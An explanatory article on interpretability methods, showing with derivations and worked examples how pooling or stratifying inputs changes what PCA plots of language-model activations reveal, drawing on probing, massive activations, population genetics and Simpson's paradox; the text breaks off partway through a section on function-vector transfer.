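# Pooled and stratified dimensionality reduction in interpretability: how the choice of inputs changes what a projection shows

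## What does a PCA plot of activations show, and what does it mean to pool or stratify the inputs?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by looking at its internals, and one of its standard tools is a scatter plot. Researchers run a language model on a batch of inputs, record a long list of numbers from inside the model for each input, and reduce each list to two coordinates, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). Points that form clusters or line up along an axis suggest something about how the model organises information. Elman was already using PCA in 1991 to follow the internal states of a simple recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

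A PCA plot of activations depends on the inputs as well as the model. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) introduces a dataset of statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", some true and some false, and a companion dataset of the same statements with "not" inserted. A researcher who wants to know how a model represents truth could plot the plain statements, the negated ones, or both together. Truth varies in all three sets, but in the combined set the presence of "not" also varies, and half of the true statements pair a city with a country it isn't in. If the three plots differ, it is unclear which one describes how the model represents truth, since the model is the same in each.

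### From a sentence to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds two updates to it: one from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and one from a small network called an MLP, which works on that position alone. The vector after layer ℓ is therefore the token's starting vector plus every update so far:

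h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (attention_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ.

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position while processing an input. Most studies take it from the residual stream, but Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, recorded six different vectors inside every layer.

A forty-layer model produces four hundred residual-stream vectors for a ten-token sentence, so researchers have to choose which ones to plot. Marks and Tegmark chose by experiment. They ran a model on a prompt ending in a true statement, copied one activation into a run on a prompt ending in a false one, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Activations over the statement's last word and its closing punctuation affected the answer, and for LLaMA-2-13B they mostly plotted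 layer 15 at the punctuation mark. The exact layer made little difference to what they saw, but the position mattered more. When they plotted activations at the last word instead, the main axes sometimes tracked the word itself, with a cluster for statements ending in "China" whether true or false.

Each of these vectors has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in LLaMA-7B. Plotting two of the raw coordinates would rarely help, because the residual stream's individual axes have no special role. A concept can lie along any direction, meaning any weighted combination of the coordinates. For the plot, PCA picks the directions along which the recorded vectors spread out most.

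### PCA, step by step

The steps below follow Jolliffe and Cadima's *Principal component analysis* (2016). *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) applies them to the activations of a language model's MLPs.

1. Collect. Run n inputs, take one activation of length p from each, and stack them as the rows of a table X.
2. Centre. Average the rows and subtract that mean from each of them, which gives a table C whose cloud of points sits around the origin.
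3. Form the covariance matrix, S = CᵀC / (n − 1). This is a p × p table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together.
4. Find the top eigenvectors. Along any unit-length direction a, the inputs have variance aᵀSa. The direction that makes this largest satisfies Sa = λa, so it is an eigenvector of S, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along it. The eigenvector with the largest λ is the first component, PC1. The next largest, at right angles to it, is PC2.
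5. Project. The dot products of a centred activation with PC1 and PC2 are its two coordinates on the plot.

PCA does not use labels such as "true" and "false"; the researcher colours the points by label afterwards. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so two programs can produce mirror images of the same plot. The components are, in Jolliffe and Cadima's words, "defined by the dataset at hand, not a priori". Calling PC1 "the model's first component" is therefore incomplete, because PC1 depends on the set of inputs as well as the model.

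Researchers can centre activations by subtracting one of several means, or they can leave them uncentred. Ning and colleagues skipped centring to keep the origin in place, so their axes maximise average squared distance from zero, whereas standard PCA maximises spread around the mean.

### What explained variance measures

The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the inputs, so λ₁ divided by that sum is the share of variance along PC1, called its explained variance. Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate this with 88 fossil teeth, each described by nine measurements. The first two components explain 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot keeps more than 95% of it and distorts the distances between teeth very little.

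The number measures only how faithfully the two-dimensional plot shows the spread of these particular inputs. There is good evidence against reading it as a ranking of what matters to the model.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes/no questions about its input, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear one). The network answered both perfectly on inputs that were not in its training data, and it computed both answers from its last internal layer in the same way. But the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for about 5%. In a plot of the top principal components, the points cluster by the easy feature, and the hard one has no visible effect. Someone with only the plot would conclude that the network had learned one task. This toy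 example is useful because the experimenters know what the network computes. The paper also reports similar biases in transformers, the type of network behind language models.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, deleted the low-variance directions from GPT-2's middle layers and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. The intact model's perplexity was 47. Keeping only the top 8 of 768 directions, which hold about 95% of the variance, raised it to 3,441. Keeping 256 directions, which hold about 99.9% of the variance, still raised it to 145.

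PC1 can also account for a high percentage of the variance because of very few vectors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that PC1's share of the variance in a small model, Pythia-160M, is 5% at the input, about 93% in layers 3 to 6, and 6% after the model's final rescaling step. In untrained copies, it stays near 4–5% throughout. Ning and colleagues found that the first token of a text has an enormous activation in both GPT-2 and LLaMA, and warn that a few such outliers can hide the structure among the other points. A PC1 with 93% of the variance may therefore reflect little more than the huge vectors of some tokens.

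Conversely, overlap on the first two components is weak evidence that a distinction is missing. *Fresh in memory* (2025) examines whether a model fine-tuned on one dataset and then on another retains a trace of the order in its activations. PC1 and PC2 each explained less than 7% of the variance, and the two groups overlapped completely on the plot. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a label from activations, could still tell them apart. Jolliffe's *Principal Component Analysis* gives an example from outside AI, in which satellites took measurements in seven spectral bands. The seventh and last component held less than 0.1% of the variance but was important for distinguishing types of land cover.

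*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) states these limits explicitly. It reports a curve in a two-dimensional view of a 2,560-dimensional space and says such plots should be read as "descriptive rather than inferential".

### Tools that use labels

Unlike PCA, probes and a few related methods start from labels. They need a contrast set, which is two collections of inputs, such as true and false statements about cities, chosen so that the difference between them isolates a concept. The difference in means, μ⁺ − μ⁻, is the vector from the average activation of one class to that of the other. A probe can use this vector as its direction or learn a direction by fitting a classifier.

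A probe's accuracy shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model relies on it. To test that, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of a vector v to the activations during a run, replacing h with h + αv, and check whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues treat a consistent change as evidence of causal influence, but caution that a direction found on one kind of input may fail on another. The choice of inputs therefore affects steering too, through the contrast set used to find v.

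### Four procedures under two names

A stratum is a subset of inputs that share a property, such as topic, template, language or task. For example, the plain city statements are one stratum and the negated ones another. A pooled analysis fits one projection to the inputs of all strata together. "Stratified analysis" can mean fitting a separate projection for each stratum, or fitting a single projection after subtracting each stratum's mean from its activations. Researchers also run PCA on class means, the average activations of inputs that share a label. They often don't report which of these four procedures they used.

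An invented example with three coordinates shows how much pooled and stratified projections can differ. Suppose the first coordinate is −5 for plain statements and +5 for negated ones. Among plain statements, the second coordinate is +2 for true statements and −2 for false ones. Among negated statements, the third coordinate is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. All other values are zero, and the four kinds of statement are equally common.

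| Procedure | Mean subtracted | What the PCA receives | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall-mean PCA | One mean of all inputs | Every input | PC1 is negation (91% of variance); PC2 is truth in plain statements (7%) |
| Stratum-centred PCA | Each stratum's own mean | Every input | PC1 is truth in plain statements (80%); PC2 is truth in negated statements (20%) |
| Per-stratum PCA | Each stratum's own mean | One stratum at a time | PC1 is truth in both plots, but along perpendicular directions |
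| Class-mean PCA (here, stratum means) | The mean of the class means | One average per stratum | PC1 is negation (100%); no other component exists |

Each of these plots is a correct PCA of the same activations, but they show different things. On the overall-mean plot, true and false negated statements overlap, and a reader might conclude that the model stops representing truth when a statement contains "not". The stratum-centred plot is a cross, with each kind of truth on its own arm. The per-stratum plots look alike because each clearly separates true from false statements along an axis labelled "PC1", but the two axes are unrelated, which the plots don't show. The plot of stratum means doesn't show any difference between true and false statements.

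All four are used in practice, sometimes in the same paper. *Fresh in memory* includes both the overall-mean plot in which the two groups overlap and a plot of dataset averages. Marks and Tegmark subtracted each dataset's own mean, which makes their joint plots of statements and negations stratum-centred. They also used a hybrid, fitting the components on the plain city statements alone and projecting other datasets onto them.

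Averaging before PCA is usually deliberate. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) studies a model playing a game over many rounds, and averages its activations across games because variation between individual games would otherwise hide the round-by-round pattern. After averaging, the percentages of variance explained describe the averages rather than individual activations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) fits PCA to a few hundred vectors, one for each role a model can play, and finds that only 4 to 19 components are needed to explain 70% of the variance among them. Across 18,777 ordinary chat replies, the same components explain between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance. The result of a PCA of averages also depends on whether each class counts once or in proportion to its size.

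PCA can give similar maps from different choices of input. In *Once upon Multivariate Analyses*, Renaud, Dufour and colleagues (2015) measured the shape of 432 house-mouse molars from mainland and island populations. PCA on all the teeth and PCA on the population means (weighted by sample size) gave similar maps of how the populations differ. The first two components explained 62% of the variance for all teeth and 77% for the means, since averaging removed the differences among mice within each population. They also ran PCA separately within each of the three best-sampled populations to find the direction in which individual mice vary most.

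A relationship in pooled data can also vanish or reverse within every stratum, which is called Simpson's paradox. For example, if most plain statements in a dataset were true and most negated ones were false, an activation coordinate could be higher for true statements overall but lower for true statements within both the plain and the negated groups.

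## Why do the principal components change with the mix of inputs?

Principal components are eigenvectors of a covariance matrix. When the inputs come from several strata, that matrix depends on how many inputs come from each stratum. A short derivation shows exactly how, and lets us predict when the first principal component (PC1) will change.

### Splitting the covariance in two

Suppose a fraction p_g of the inputs belongs to stratum g, whose activations have mean μ_g and covariance S_g. The overall mean is μ = Σ p_g μ_g. An activation h in stratum g differs from it by

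h − μ = (h − μ_g) + (μ_g − μ).

The first part is the input's deviation from its own stratum's mean, and the second is that stratum's deviation from the overall mean. The pooled covariance S is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over all inputs (dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes no practical difference). Multiplying out gives four terms. The two cross terms vanish, because h − μ_g averages to zero inside each stratum. That leaves

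S = Σ p_g S_g + Σ p_g (μ_g − μ)(μ_g − μ)ᵀ.

The first sum is the within-group covariance, a weighted average of the strata's covariances. The second is the between-group covariance, the spread of the stratum means. Both contain the shares p_g, so a new mix can change S even if every μ_g and S_g stays the same.

With two strata, let the shares be p and 1 − p and let d = μ₁ − μ₂ be the difference between the means. The first mean lies (1 − p)d from the overall mean and the second lies −pd from it, so the between-group term is

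p(1 − p)² ddᵀ + (1 − p)p² ddᵀ = p(1 − p) ddᵀ.

This adds variance only along d. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even mix, 0.09 for a 10/90 mix and about 0.01 for a 1/99 mix. Researchers often balance their datasets for good reasons, but an even mix also maximizes the variance from the difference between two strata.

### Two topics in different proportions

Suppose a researcher records activations on true and false statements about two topics. Within each topic, the activations have variance 4 along a truth axis and variance 1 along a perpendicular topic axis. The topic means are 6 units apart along the topic axis. In the pooled data, the variance along the truth axis is 4 for any mix of the two topics, but the variance along the topic axis is 1 + 36p(1 − p), where p is the smaller topic's share of the data.

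| Smaller topic's share | Variance on topic axis | Variance on truth axis | PC1 and its explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 | 4 | Topic (71%) |
| 20% | 6.8 | 4 | Topic (63%) |
| 10% | 4.2 | 4 | Topic (51%) |
| 8% | 3.6 | 4 | Truth (52%) |
| 5% | 2.7 | 4 | Truth (60%) |
| 1% | 1.4 | 4 | Truth (75%) |

The order switches when the smaller topic's share, p, is about 9.2%, where 36p(1 − p) = 3. In a set of 1,000 statements, replacing 20 of the smaller topic's 100 statements with statements from the larger topic rotates PC1 by 90 degrees. The model and its activation for any given statement stay the same.

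If the activations have only two axes, the switch just swaps the axes of the plot. Real activations have many more, so the switch can change what a two-dimensional plot shows. Suppose the activations also vary with sentence length, with variance 5 along a third axis in both topics. At an even mix, the variances are 10 for topic, 5 for length and 4 for truth, so the plot leaves out truth. At a 5% share, they are 5 for length, 4 for truth and 2.7 for topic, so the plot leaves out topic. Two researchers who ran the same model on different mixes could therefore disagree about whether truth is visible in its activations.

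The switch is sudden only because d runs exactly along the topic axis. If the topic means also lay 1 apart on the truth axis, perhaps because one topic had more true statements, PC1 would blend topic and truth. It would lie about 14° from the topic axis at an even mix, 47° at the 9.2% share and 78° at a 5% share. A reader could mistake this blend for a single concept in the model, although its angle depends on the dataset.

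### When two eigenvalues are close

Near the crossing point, PC1 also depends on which particular inputs the researcher happened to draw. A finite sample never reproduces the true covariance exactly. If the sample shows a small spurious covariance e between two axes with variances λ₁ and λ₂, the estimated PC1 tilts away from the first axis by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2e / (λ₁ − λ₂).

The gap between the eigenvalues is in the denominator, so the same sampling error causes a much larger tilt when the gap is small. For n roughly normally distributed inputs, e is typically around √(λ₁λ₂/n). With 400 inputs and an even mix of topics, the variances are 10 and 4, and the tilt is about 3°. At a 9.5% share, the variances are 4.1 and 4, and the tilt is nearly 40°. Even 40,000 inputs at this share would leave a tilt of about 12°. With 400 inputs at this share, each variance is also off by about 0.3,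 three times the gap, so which axis comes first is close to random.

If the first two eigenvalues are equal, every direction in the plane they span has the same variance, so the choice of PC1 within that plane is arbitrary. The plane can still be stable if the third eigenvalue is much smaller than the first two. A claim about how clusters are arranged in the PC1–PC2 plane can therefore remain true after resampling even if a claim about what PC1 means does not.

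### A few very large vectors

For a rare group, p(1 − p) is small, but it is multiplied by the squared distance d², so a group that is far enough away can still determine the direction of PC1. Language models produce such groups through massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that PC1 explained 99.7% of the variance at one early layer of Qwen3-8B, but 2.9% once the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths were removed. If the removed activations all lie near one point, the two-group formula implies that this point is about 200 times as far from the mean of the other activations as those activations typically are.

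The evidence suggests they do sit near one point. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that in Qwen3-4B, the affected token's vector keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and across layers once it emerges. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the cause to a few early MLP blocks, which strongly amplify any token whose vector lines up with a particular trigger direction. The residual stream is a running sum, so the large vector persists through the middle layers.

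Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that a single vector much longer than the rest must dominate an uncentred analysis. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Projecting every vector onto the first token's direction captures M plus a fraction c of R, which depends on how closely the others align with that direction. The top component captures at least as much as any other direction, so its share of the total is at least (M + cR)/(M + R). If the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 others, that share is over 99.9%. In several models the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP's contribution to that token in LLaMA3 8B, its vector stayed at most twice as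 long as the others, and the collapse towards a single direction disappeared. Centring doesn't solve the problem, because the mean cannot be close to both the outlier and all the other vectors.

Leaving out the first token is a common remedy, but it works only in some models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* refitted PCA on different selections of tokens from the same texts, with these results for PC1's share of the variance:

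| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In the last two models, massive activations also occur at ordinary tokens later in the text, so a researcher has to check the lengths of the vectors as well as their token positions.

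The length of the texts also affects PC1's share of the variance. For Pythia-160M, the same paper reports a share of 87.6% on text cut into 128-token chunks, 66.6% on 512-token chunks and 33.0% on 2,049-token chunks. The ratio of PC1's variance to all other variance is therefore about 7, 2 and 0.5. This ratio falls roughly fourfold each time the chunk length quadruples, as the formula predicts if every chunk contains about the same number of huge vectors. Someone who changed only the chunk length could easily mistake the resulting shift in PC1's share for a change in how the model represents text.

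These vectors are still important to some models. Removing the PC1 direction from the output of one early MLP in Llama-3.1-8B raised the model's prediction loss from 2.6 to 10.9, while removing a random direction left it unchanged. In GPT-2, the equivalent removal did no harm. Dropping the outliers from a plot is reasonable when the plot is about the content of the text, but the model may still need them.

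Massive activations can distort other measures that weight directions by variance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds activations from a small number of learned directions, and researchers often score it by the variance it explains. The paper's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

### Signals outside the top components

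Conversely, a real difference between groups can have too little variance to show up in the plot. PCA ranks a unit direction a by its total variance, aᵀSa, where S is the total covariance. How well a linear probe can separate two groups along a depends instead on the gap between their means relative to the variance within the groups, (aᵀd)² / (aᵀWa), where d is the difference between the means and W is the within-group covariance.

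For example, two equally common groups might have means 1 apart in some direction, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group. If each group is normally distributed, a threshold at the midpoint, two standard deviations from either mean, sorts about 98% of the inputs correctly. But the total variance in that direction is only about 0.31 (0.25 between the groups plus 0.06 within them), and in a space with thousands of dimensions, many other directions may have more.

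The trace of training order that *Fresh in memory* found in a language model is a signal of this kind. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in successive stages on questions and answers about historical people, replacing their names with random aliases. They then asked the model about the aliases in a new form of question and recorded its activations. In the two-stage model whose PCA plot showed complete overlap between the two stages' aliases, the first ten components together explained less than 30% of the variance. Probes could still tell the two groups apart with about 70% accuracy at one token position where the groups' activations had the same distribution of lengths.

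The signal was stronger in a model trained in six stages. Probes distinguished first-stage from last-stage aliases with over 90% accuracy on aliases held out from probe training. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to chance, 50%. A plane fitted to the six stage averages showed the stages in training order, but it accounted for only 1.13% of the variance of the individual activations.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not claim that their model uses this information in normal operation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, give causal evidence that a smaller network does use a low-variance direction. Like the small network described earlier, theirs learned an easy feature, the value of one binary input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four others was odd. When they kept only the top two principal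 components of its last internal layer, its accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one, where it stayed until they kept at least four components. Adding or subtracting the difference in means for the hard feature flipped the network's answers about that feature and left its answers about the easy one unchanged, except when the change was extremely large.

Part of the bias towards easy features comes from the order of learning. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, although the easy feature still had more variance. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard one into later and later components. The bias sometimes reverses. Some image networks (ResNets) gave more variance to shape than to colour, even though shape was harder to learn. With dropout, a training method that switches off random units, some optimisers produced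 a slight bias towards the hard feature.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that a feature present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. They attribute this to the network getting more training on common features. But they drew their test inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the factor p(1 − p) was 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one. Some of the gap may therefore come from the mix of test inputs rather than from what the network learned. Measuring both features on a balanced test set would show how much of the gap is due to training.

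### The same problem in population genetics

Population geneticists were studying the effect of sample composition on PCA well over a decade ago. In their plots, each point is a person, and PCA computes the point's coordinates from thousands of sites in the genome where people differ. Researchers infer shared ancestry and past migrations from the arrangement of the points.

*A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* (McVean, 2009) derives where two populations should fall on PC1. The distance between them depends on how long ago they split, but their positions relative to the origin depend on the sample sizes, and the larger sample lies closer. This matches the two-group derivation, in which the means lie (1 − p)d and −pd from the overall mean. With 80 genomes from one population and 20 from the other, the smaller sample lies four times as far from the origin as the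 larger one.

The consequences are worse with more populations. McVean modelled nine populations on a square grid, each exchanging migrants with its neighbours. With equal samples, the first two components reproduced the grid, but with unequal samples they distorted it. *Theoretical Formulation of Principal Components Analysis* (2010) gives a simpler case, in which three equally related populations appear unevenly spaced because their sample sizes differ. In *A spectral theory for Wright's inbreeding coefficients and related quantities*, François and Gain (2021) split the genotype data into between-population and within-population parts, the same decomposition as for activations. They used it to connect PCA to F_ST, the field's standard measure of how much genetic variation lies between populations.

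*Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* (Elhaik, 2022) draws a much harsher conclusion. One of its tests replaces genomes with colours, so that the right answer is known. Red, green, blue and black each have three coordinates, and with equal sample sizes PCA places black at the same distance from the other three. Elhaik could bring black closest to any one of them by changing only the sample sizes. Increasing all the sample sizes in proportion changed nothing, as expected from a formula that uses only each group's share of the total.

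Elhaik also varied the group sizes in human genetic data. With 5 Africans, 25 Europeans, 10 Asians and 20 Oceanians, East Asians looked like a mixture of the other three groups. With 5 Africans, 10 Europeans, 15 Asians and 20 Oceanians, Europeans fell on a line between Africans and East Asians. Elhaik argued that geneticists should stop using PCA for such investigations and should re-evaluate between 32,000 and 216,000 published studies.

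*Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, a direct reply in code by the GitHub user dshriner, reworks the colour example to separate two steps that a PCA plot combines: rotating the data onto new axes and discarding some of those axes. Rotation alone preserves every distance, so if a researcher keeps all three components, the distances between the colours are exact whatever the sample sizes. The sample sizes only determine which direction a two-dimensional plot leaves out.

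A constructive case for PCA had also appeared shortly before Elhaik's paper. *A geometric relationship of F2, F3 and F4-statistics with principal component analysis* (Peter, 2022) showed that several standard tests for mixed ancestry have a geometric meaning on a PCA plot. In two datasets, one from western Eurasia and one worldwide, the first few components were enough to approximate most of those statistics. Researchers can also measure how stable a plot is. Using *Pandora*, a tool for this purpose, its developers found that a plot of 813 present-day West Eurasians and 13 ancient individuals was very stable. But a stable result for one collection of people doesn't guarantee the same picture for another. *Typological thinking in human genomics research* describes how the separate continental clusters in two widely used datasets, one of which deliberately favoured isolated groups, blur into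 a continuum in a sample from New York City.

Elhaik's demonstrations are a convincing warning against reading history from a single plot. They are a weaker argument for abandoning PCA, because the effect of sample size is predictable and researchers can vary it deliberately. McVean's remedy was to subsample the populations to more equal sizes. That suits a map of populations, where there is no reason to give one population more space than another. It is less clear what equal sizes would mean for a language model, because researchers can define strata by topic, template or language, and balancing one property can leave the others uneven.

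### Methods built for grouped data

Subtracting each stratum's own mean removes the between-group term but leaves the weighted average Σ p_g S_g, so PCA still depends on the mix whenever the strata have different covariances. In the earlier example, truth has a variance of 4 along one axis in plain statements and 1 along a perpendicular axis in negated ones. PC1 of the stratum-centred data switches from the first axis to the second once more than 80% of the statements are negated.

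Two methods handle groups more explicitly. Contrastive PCA, which Abubakar Abid, James Zou and colleagues published in 2018, compares a target dataset with a background dataset. The background should contain the variation that the researcher wants to ignore but lack the variation of interest. The method takes the top eigenvectors of

C_target − α C_background,

where the two matrices are the datasets' covariances and α ≥ 0 sets the strength of the subtraction. At α = 0 this is ordinary PCA of the target. As α grows, the method increasingly penalises directions that vary in the background.

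In the two-topic example, the target could be the even mix, with variance 10 for topic and 4 for truth. The background could be an even mix of true statements only, with variance 10 for topic and, say, 0.5 for truth. At α = 1, the difference is 0 for topic and 3.5 for truth, so truth is the first component. But if the background has a 5/95 mix of topics, its topic variance is only 2.7. The difference at α = 1 is then 7.3 for topic and still 3.5 for truth, so topic is the first component until α exceeds about 2.7. Contrastive PCA therefore depends on the mix of inputs in two datasets instead of one.

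It also has no single correct α. Researchers usually try several values and compare the plots, which makes it easy to choose the one that shows the expected clusters. A very large α favours directions with almost no background variance. When there are fewer background inputs than dimensions, some directions have no background variance only because the sample is too small. If the background contains the signal of interest, the method subtracts that too.

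Common principal components, which Bernhard Flury introduced in 1984, assumes that all strata share the same axes but can have different amounts of variance along them:

S_g = B Λ_g Bᵀ for every stratum g.

The columns of B are the shared axes, and Λ_g is a diagonal matrix of stratum g's variances. Fitting the model means finding the B that brings every BᵀS_gB as close to diagonal as possible, usually by maximum likelihood. Both topics have variance 4 on the truth axis and 1 on the topic axis, so they satisfy the assumption exactly and the method recovers those axes at any mix of topics. For the plain and negated statements, it would find two truth axes and show that each stratum varies along only one of them, which the separate plots did not reveal.

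The assumption is strong, because two covariance matrices share all their eigenvectors only if S₁S₂ = S₂S₁, and even a small rotation between strata breaks this equality. When the assumption fails, B is a compromise that may describe neither stratum well. The components also have no natural order, because the axis with the most variance in one stratum can have the least in another. Since the method uses only within-group covariances, it cannot show how the stratum means differ.

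The main practical obstacle with language models is that maximum-likelihood fitting needs more inputs in each stratum than there are dimensions, and activations often have thousands of dimensions. Ordinary PCA can reduce the activations first, but if it pools the strata, the mix of inputs again determines which directions are kept.

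## When does pooling reverse a relationship that holds inside every group?

Pooling can reverse a relationship as well as hide it, so two activation coordinates that rise together in every stratum can move in opposite directions in the pooled data. This requires the stratum means to slope downward and lie far enough apart to outweigh the upward slope within the strata. *Simpson's paradox visualized* describes the usual scatter plot, in which each group has a rising line but the groups' midpoints descend from left to right.

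### An example with two groups

Take two equally large groups of inputs and two activation coordinates, x and y. Within each group, x and y both have variance 1 and their covariance is +0.8, so their correlation is also +0.8. The group means are (−2, 2) and (2, −2), which makes the difference between them d = (−4, 4). The pooled covariance matrix is the within-group matrix plus p(1 − p)ddᵀ. With a semicolon between rows, that is

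[1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] + 0.25 × [16, −16; −16, 16] = [5, −3.2; −3.2, 5].

The pooled correlation is −3.2/5 = −0.64. PC1 changes as well:

| Inputs | Correlation | Variance along (1, 1) | Variance along (1, −1) | PC1 and its explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either group alone | +0.80 | 1.8 | 0.2 | (1, 1), 90% |
| Both groups pooled | −0.64 | 1.8 | 8.2 | (1, −1), 82% |

The pooled PC1 is perpendicular to each group's PC1 and runs along the direction in which each group varies least. A two-dimensional plot would still show the groups' main axis as PC2, which accounts for 18% of the variance.

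A plot of the two group means would show only the falling relationship. Epidemiologists use the term "ecological fallacy" for treating such a plot as evidence about individuals. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* recounts how Robinson showed in 1950 that correlations between individuals can differ markedly from correlations between group averages. The paper also criticises the opposite assumption, that the individual-level correlation is always the truer one. Both correlations are real, and which one matters depends on the question.

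### The general condition

Let c_g be the covariance of x and y within group g, (x_g, y_g) the group's mean and (x̄, ȳ) the overall mean. For these two coordinates, the split into within-group and between-group covariance is

cov(x, y) = Σ p_g c_g + Σ p_g (x_g − x̄)(y_g − ȳ).

If x and y rise together in every group, the within-group sum is positive. The pooled relationship reverses when the between-group sum is negative and larger in size. For two groups with an average within-group covariance of c, the condition is

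p(1 − p) d_x d_y < −c.

In the example, c is 0.8 and d_x d_y is −16, so the correlation reverses when p(1 − p) exceeds 0.05. The pooled correlation is therefore negative unless the smaller group's share is below about 5%, and at a 1% share it is +0.55. Reversal also depends on the distance between the groups. If two equally large groups have means at (−a, a) and (a, −a), the correlation reverses once a exceeds 0.89, which is a gap of about 1.8 within-group standard deviations on each coordinate.

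PC1 turns by 90 degrees here only because x and y have equal variances. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) illustrates Simpson's paradox with a milder case, the sepals of 150 iris flowers from three species. Sepal length and width have a correlation of −0.12 across all the flowers, but +0.74, +0.53 and +0.46 within the species. Length varies much more than width, so PC1 stays fairly close to the length axis, about 5° below it in the pooled data and about 26° above it once each species' mean is subtracted. A reader of the pooled plot would get the sign of the within-species relationship wrong but would still correctly see that length contributes most to PC1.

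A reversal also causes trouble for methods that compromise between pooled and separate projections. *Globally aligned Principal Component Analysis for multi-group data* (2026) fits components to each group but pulls them towards the pooled ones, in effect by adding variance along the pooled directions. It does this because a group often has other directions that explain only slightly less variance and match the pooled components much better. In the two-group example, however, each group has a variance of 0.2 along the pooled PC1, against 1.8 along its own PC1. Each group's PC1 would therefore stay the same until the method added more than 1.6 to the variance along the pooled PC1, at which point it would be replaced by the direction in which the group hardly varies.

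### Balance prevents a reversal

If the groups have the same mean on either coordinate, the between-group sum is zero and pooling cannot reverse the relationship. The same is true of yes/no variables, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the theorem that a reversal can occur only if group membership correlates with both variables.

Pooling can reverse the difference between true and false statements. Suppose an activation coordinate averages 3 for true plain statements and 4 for false ones, and 0 for true negated statements and 1 for false ones. True statements average 1 lower in both groups. If the dataset has equal numbers of plain and negated statements, but 90% of the plain ones and only 10% of the negated ones are true, the pooled averages are 2.7 for true statements and 1.3 for false ones. The pooled difference in means on this coordinate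 then has the opposite sign from the difference within each group. If half of each group is true, the pooled averages are 1.5 and 2.5, so true statements again average 1 lower.

Researchers disagree about how often reversals occur in practice. The Stanford entry cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, who found a reversal in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. In *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (2013), Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues argue that the paradox is more common than people think, especially when researchers draw conclusions about subgroups or individuals from a whole population. The 3% figure is probably a poor guide to activations. Interpretability researchers choose topics, templates and tasks because they differ, and their means can lie far apart on many coordinates at once.

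### Function vectors that seemed to transfer worse when they were more alike

A function vector is a steering vector extracted from worked examples in a prompt. If a prompt lists several words with their opposites, the model picks up the task, and the function vector is meant to capture that task as a direction. Adding the vector to a run without examples should make the model give opposites. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether a vector extracted with one prompt template works with others, and Nadaf (2026) studied this kind of transfer on a larger scale in *Steerable but Not Decodable*.

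For each task and template, Nadaf computed a vector by averaging the final-token activations over prompts with correct worked examples and subtracting the average over prompts without examples. Nadaf could insert a vector extracted with the template "The opposite of hot is" into a run on "antonym(hot) =". Transfer accuracy is the share of these runs that give the correct answer. Nadaf compared this accuracy with the cosine similarity between the two templates' vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. One would expect similar vectors to be interchangeable.

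In a preliminary study, Nadaf found the opposite, that more similar vectors transferred less accurately. The study tested Llama-3.1-8B on giving antonyms, capitalising words and flipping the sentiment of a phrase. Eight templates and 16 layers gave 2,688 ordered pairs of vectors for each version of the model. The correlation between similarity and transfer accuracy was −0.572 in the base model and −0.361 in the instruction-tuned one. In the base model, transfer failed for 98% of the pairs with a similarity above 0.8 and 33% of those below 0.1. Nadaf nearly wrote a paper about how geometric alignment works against transfer.

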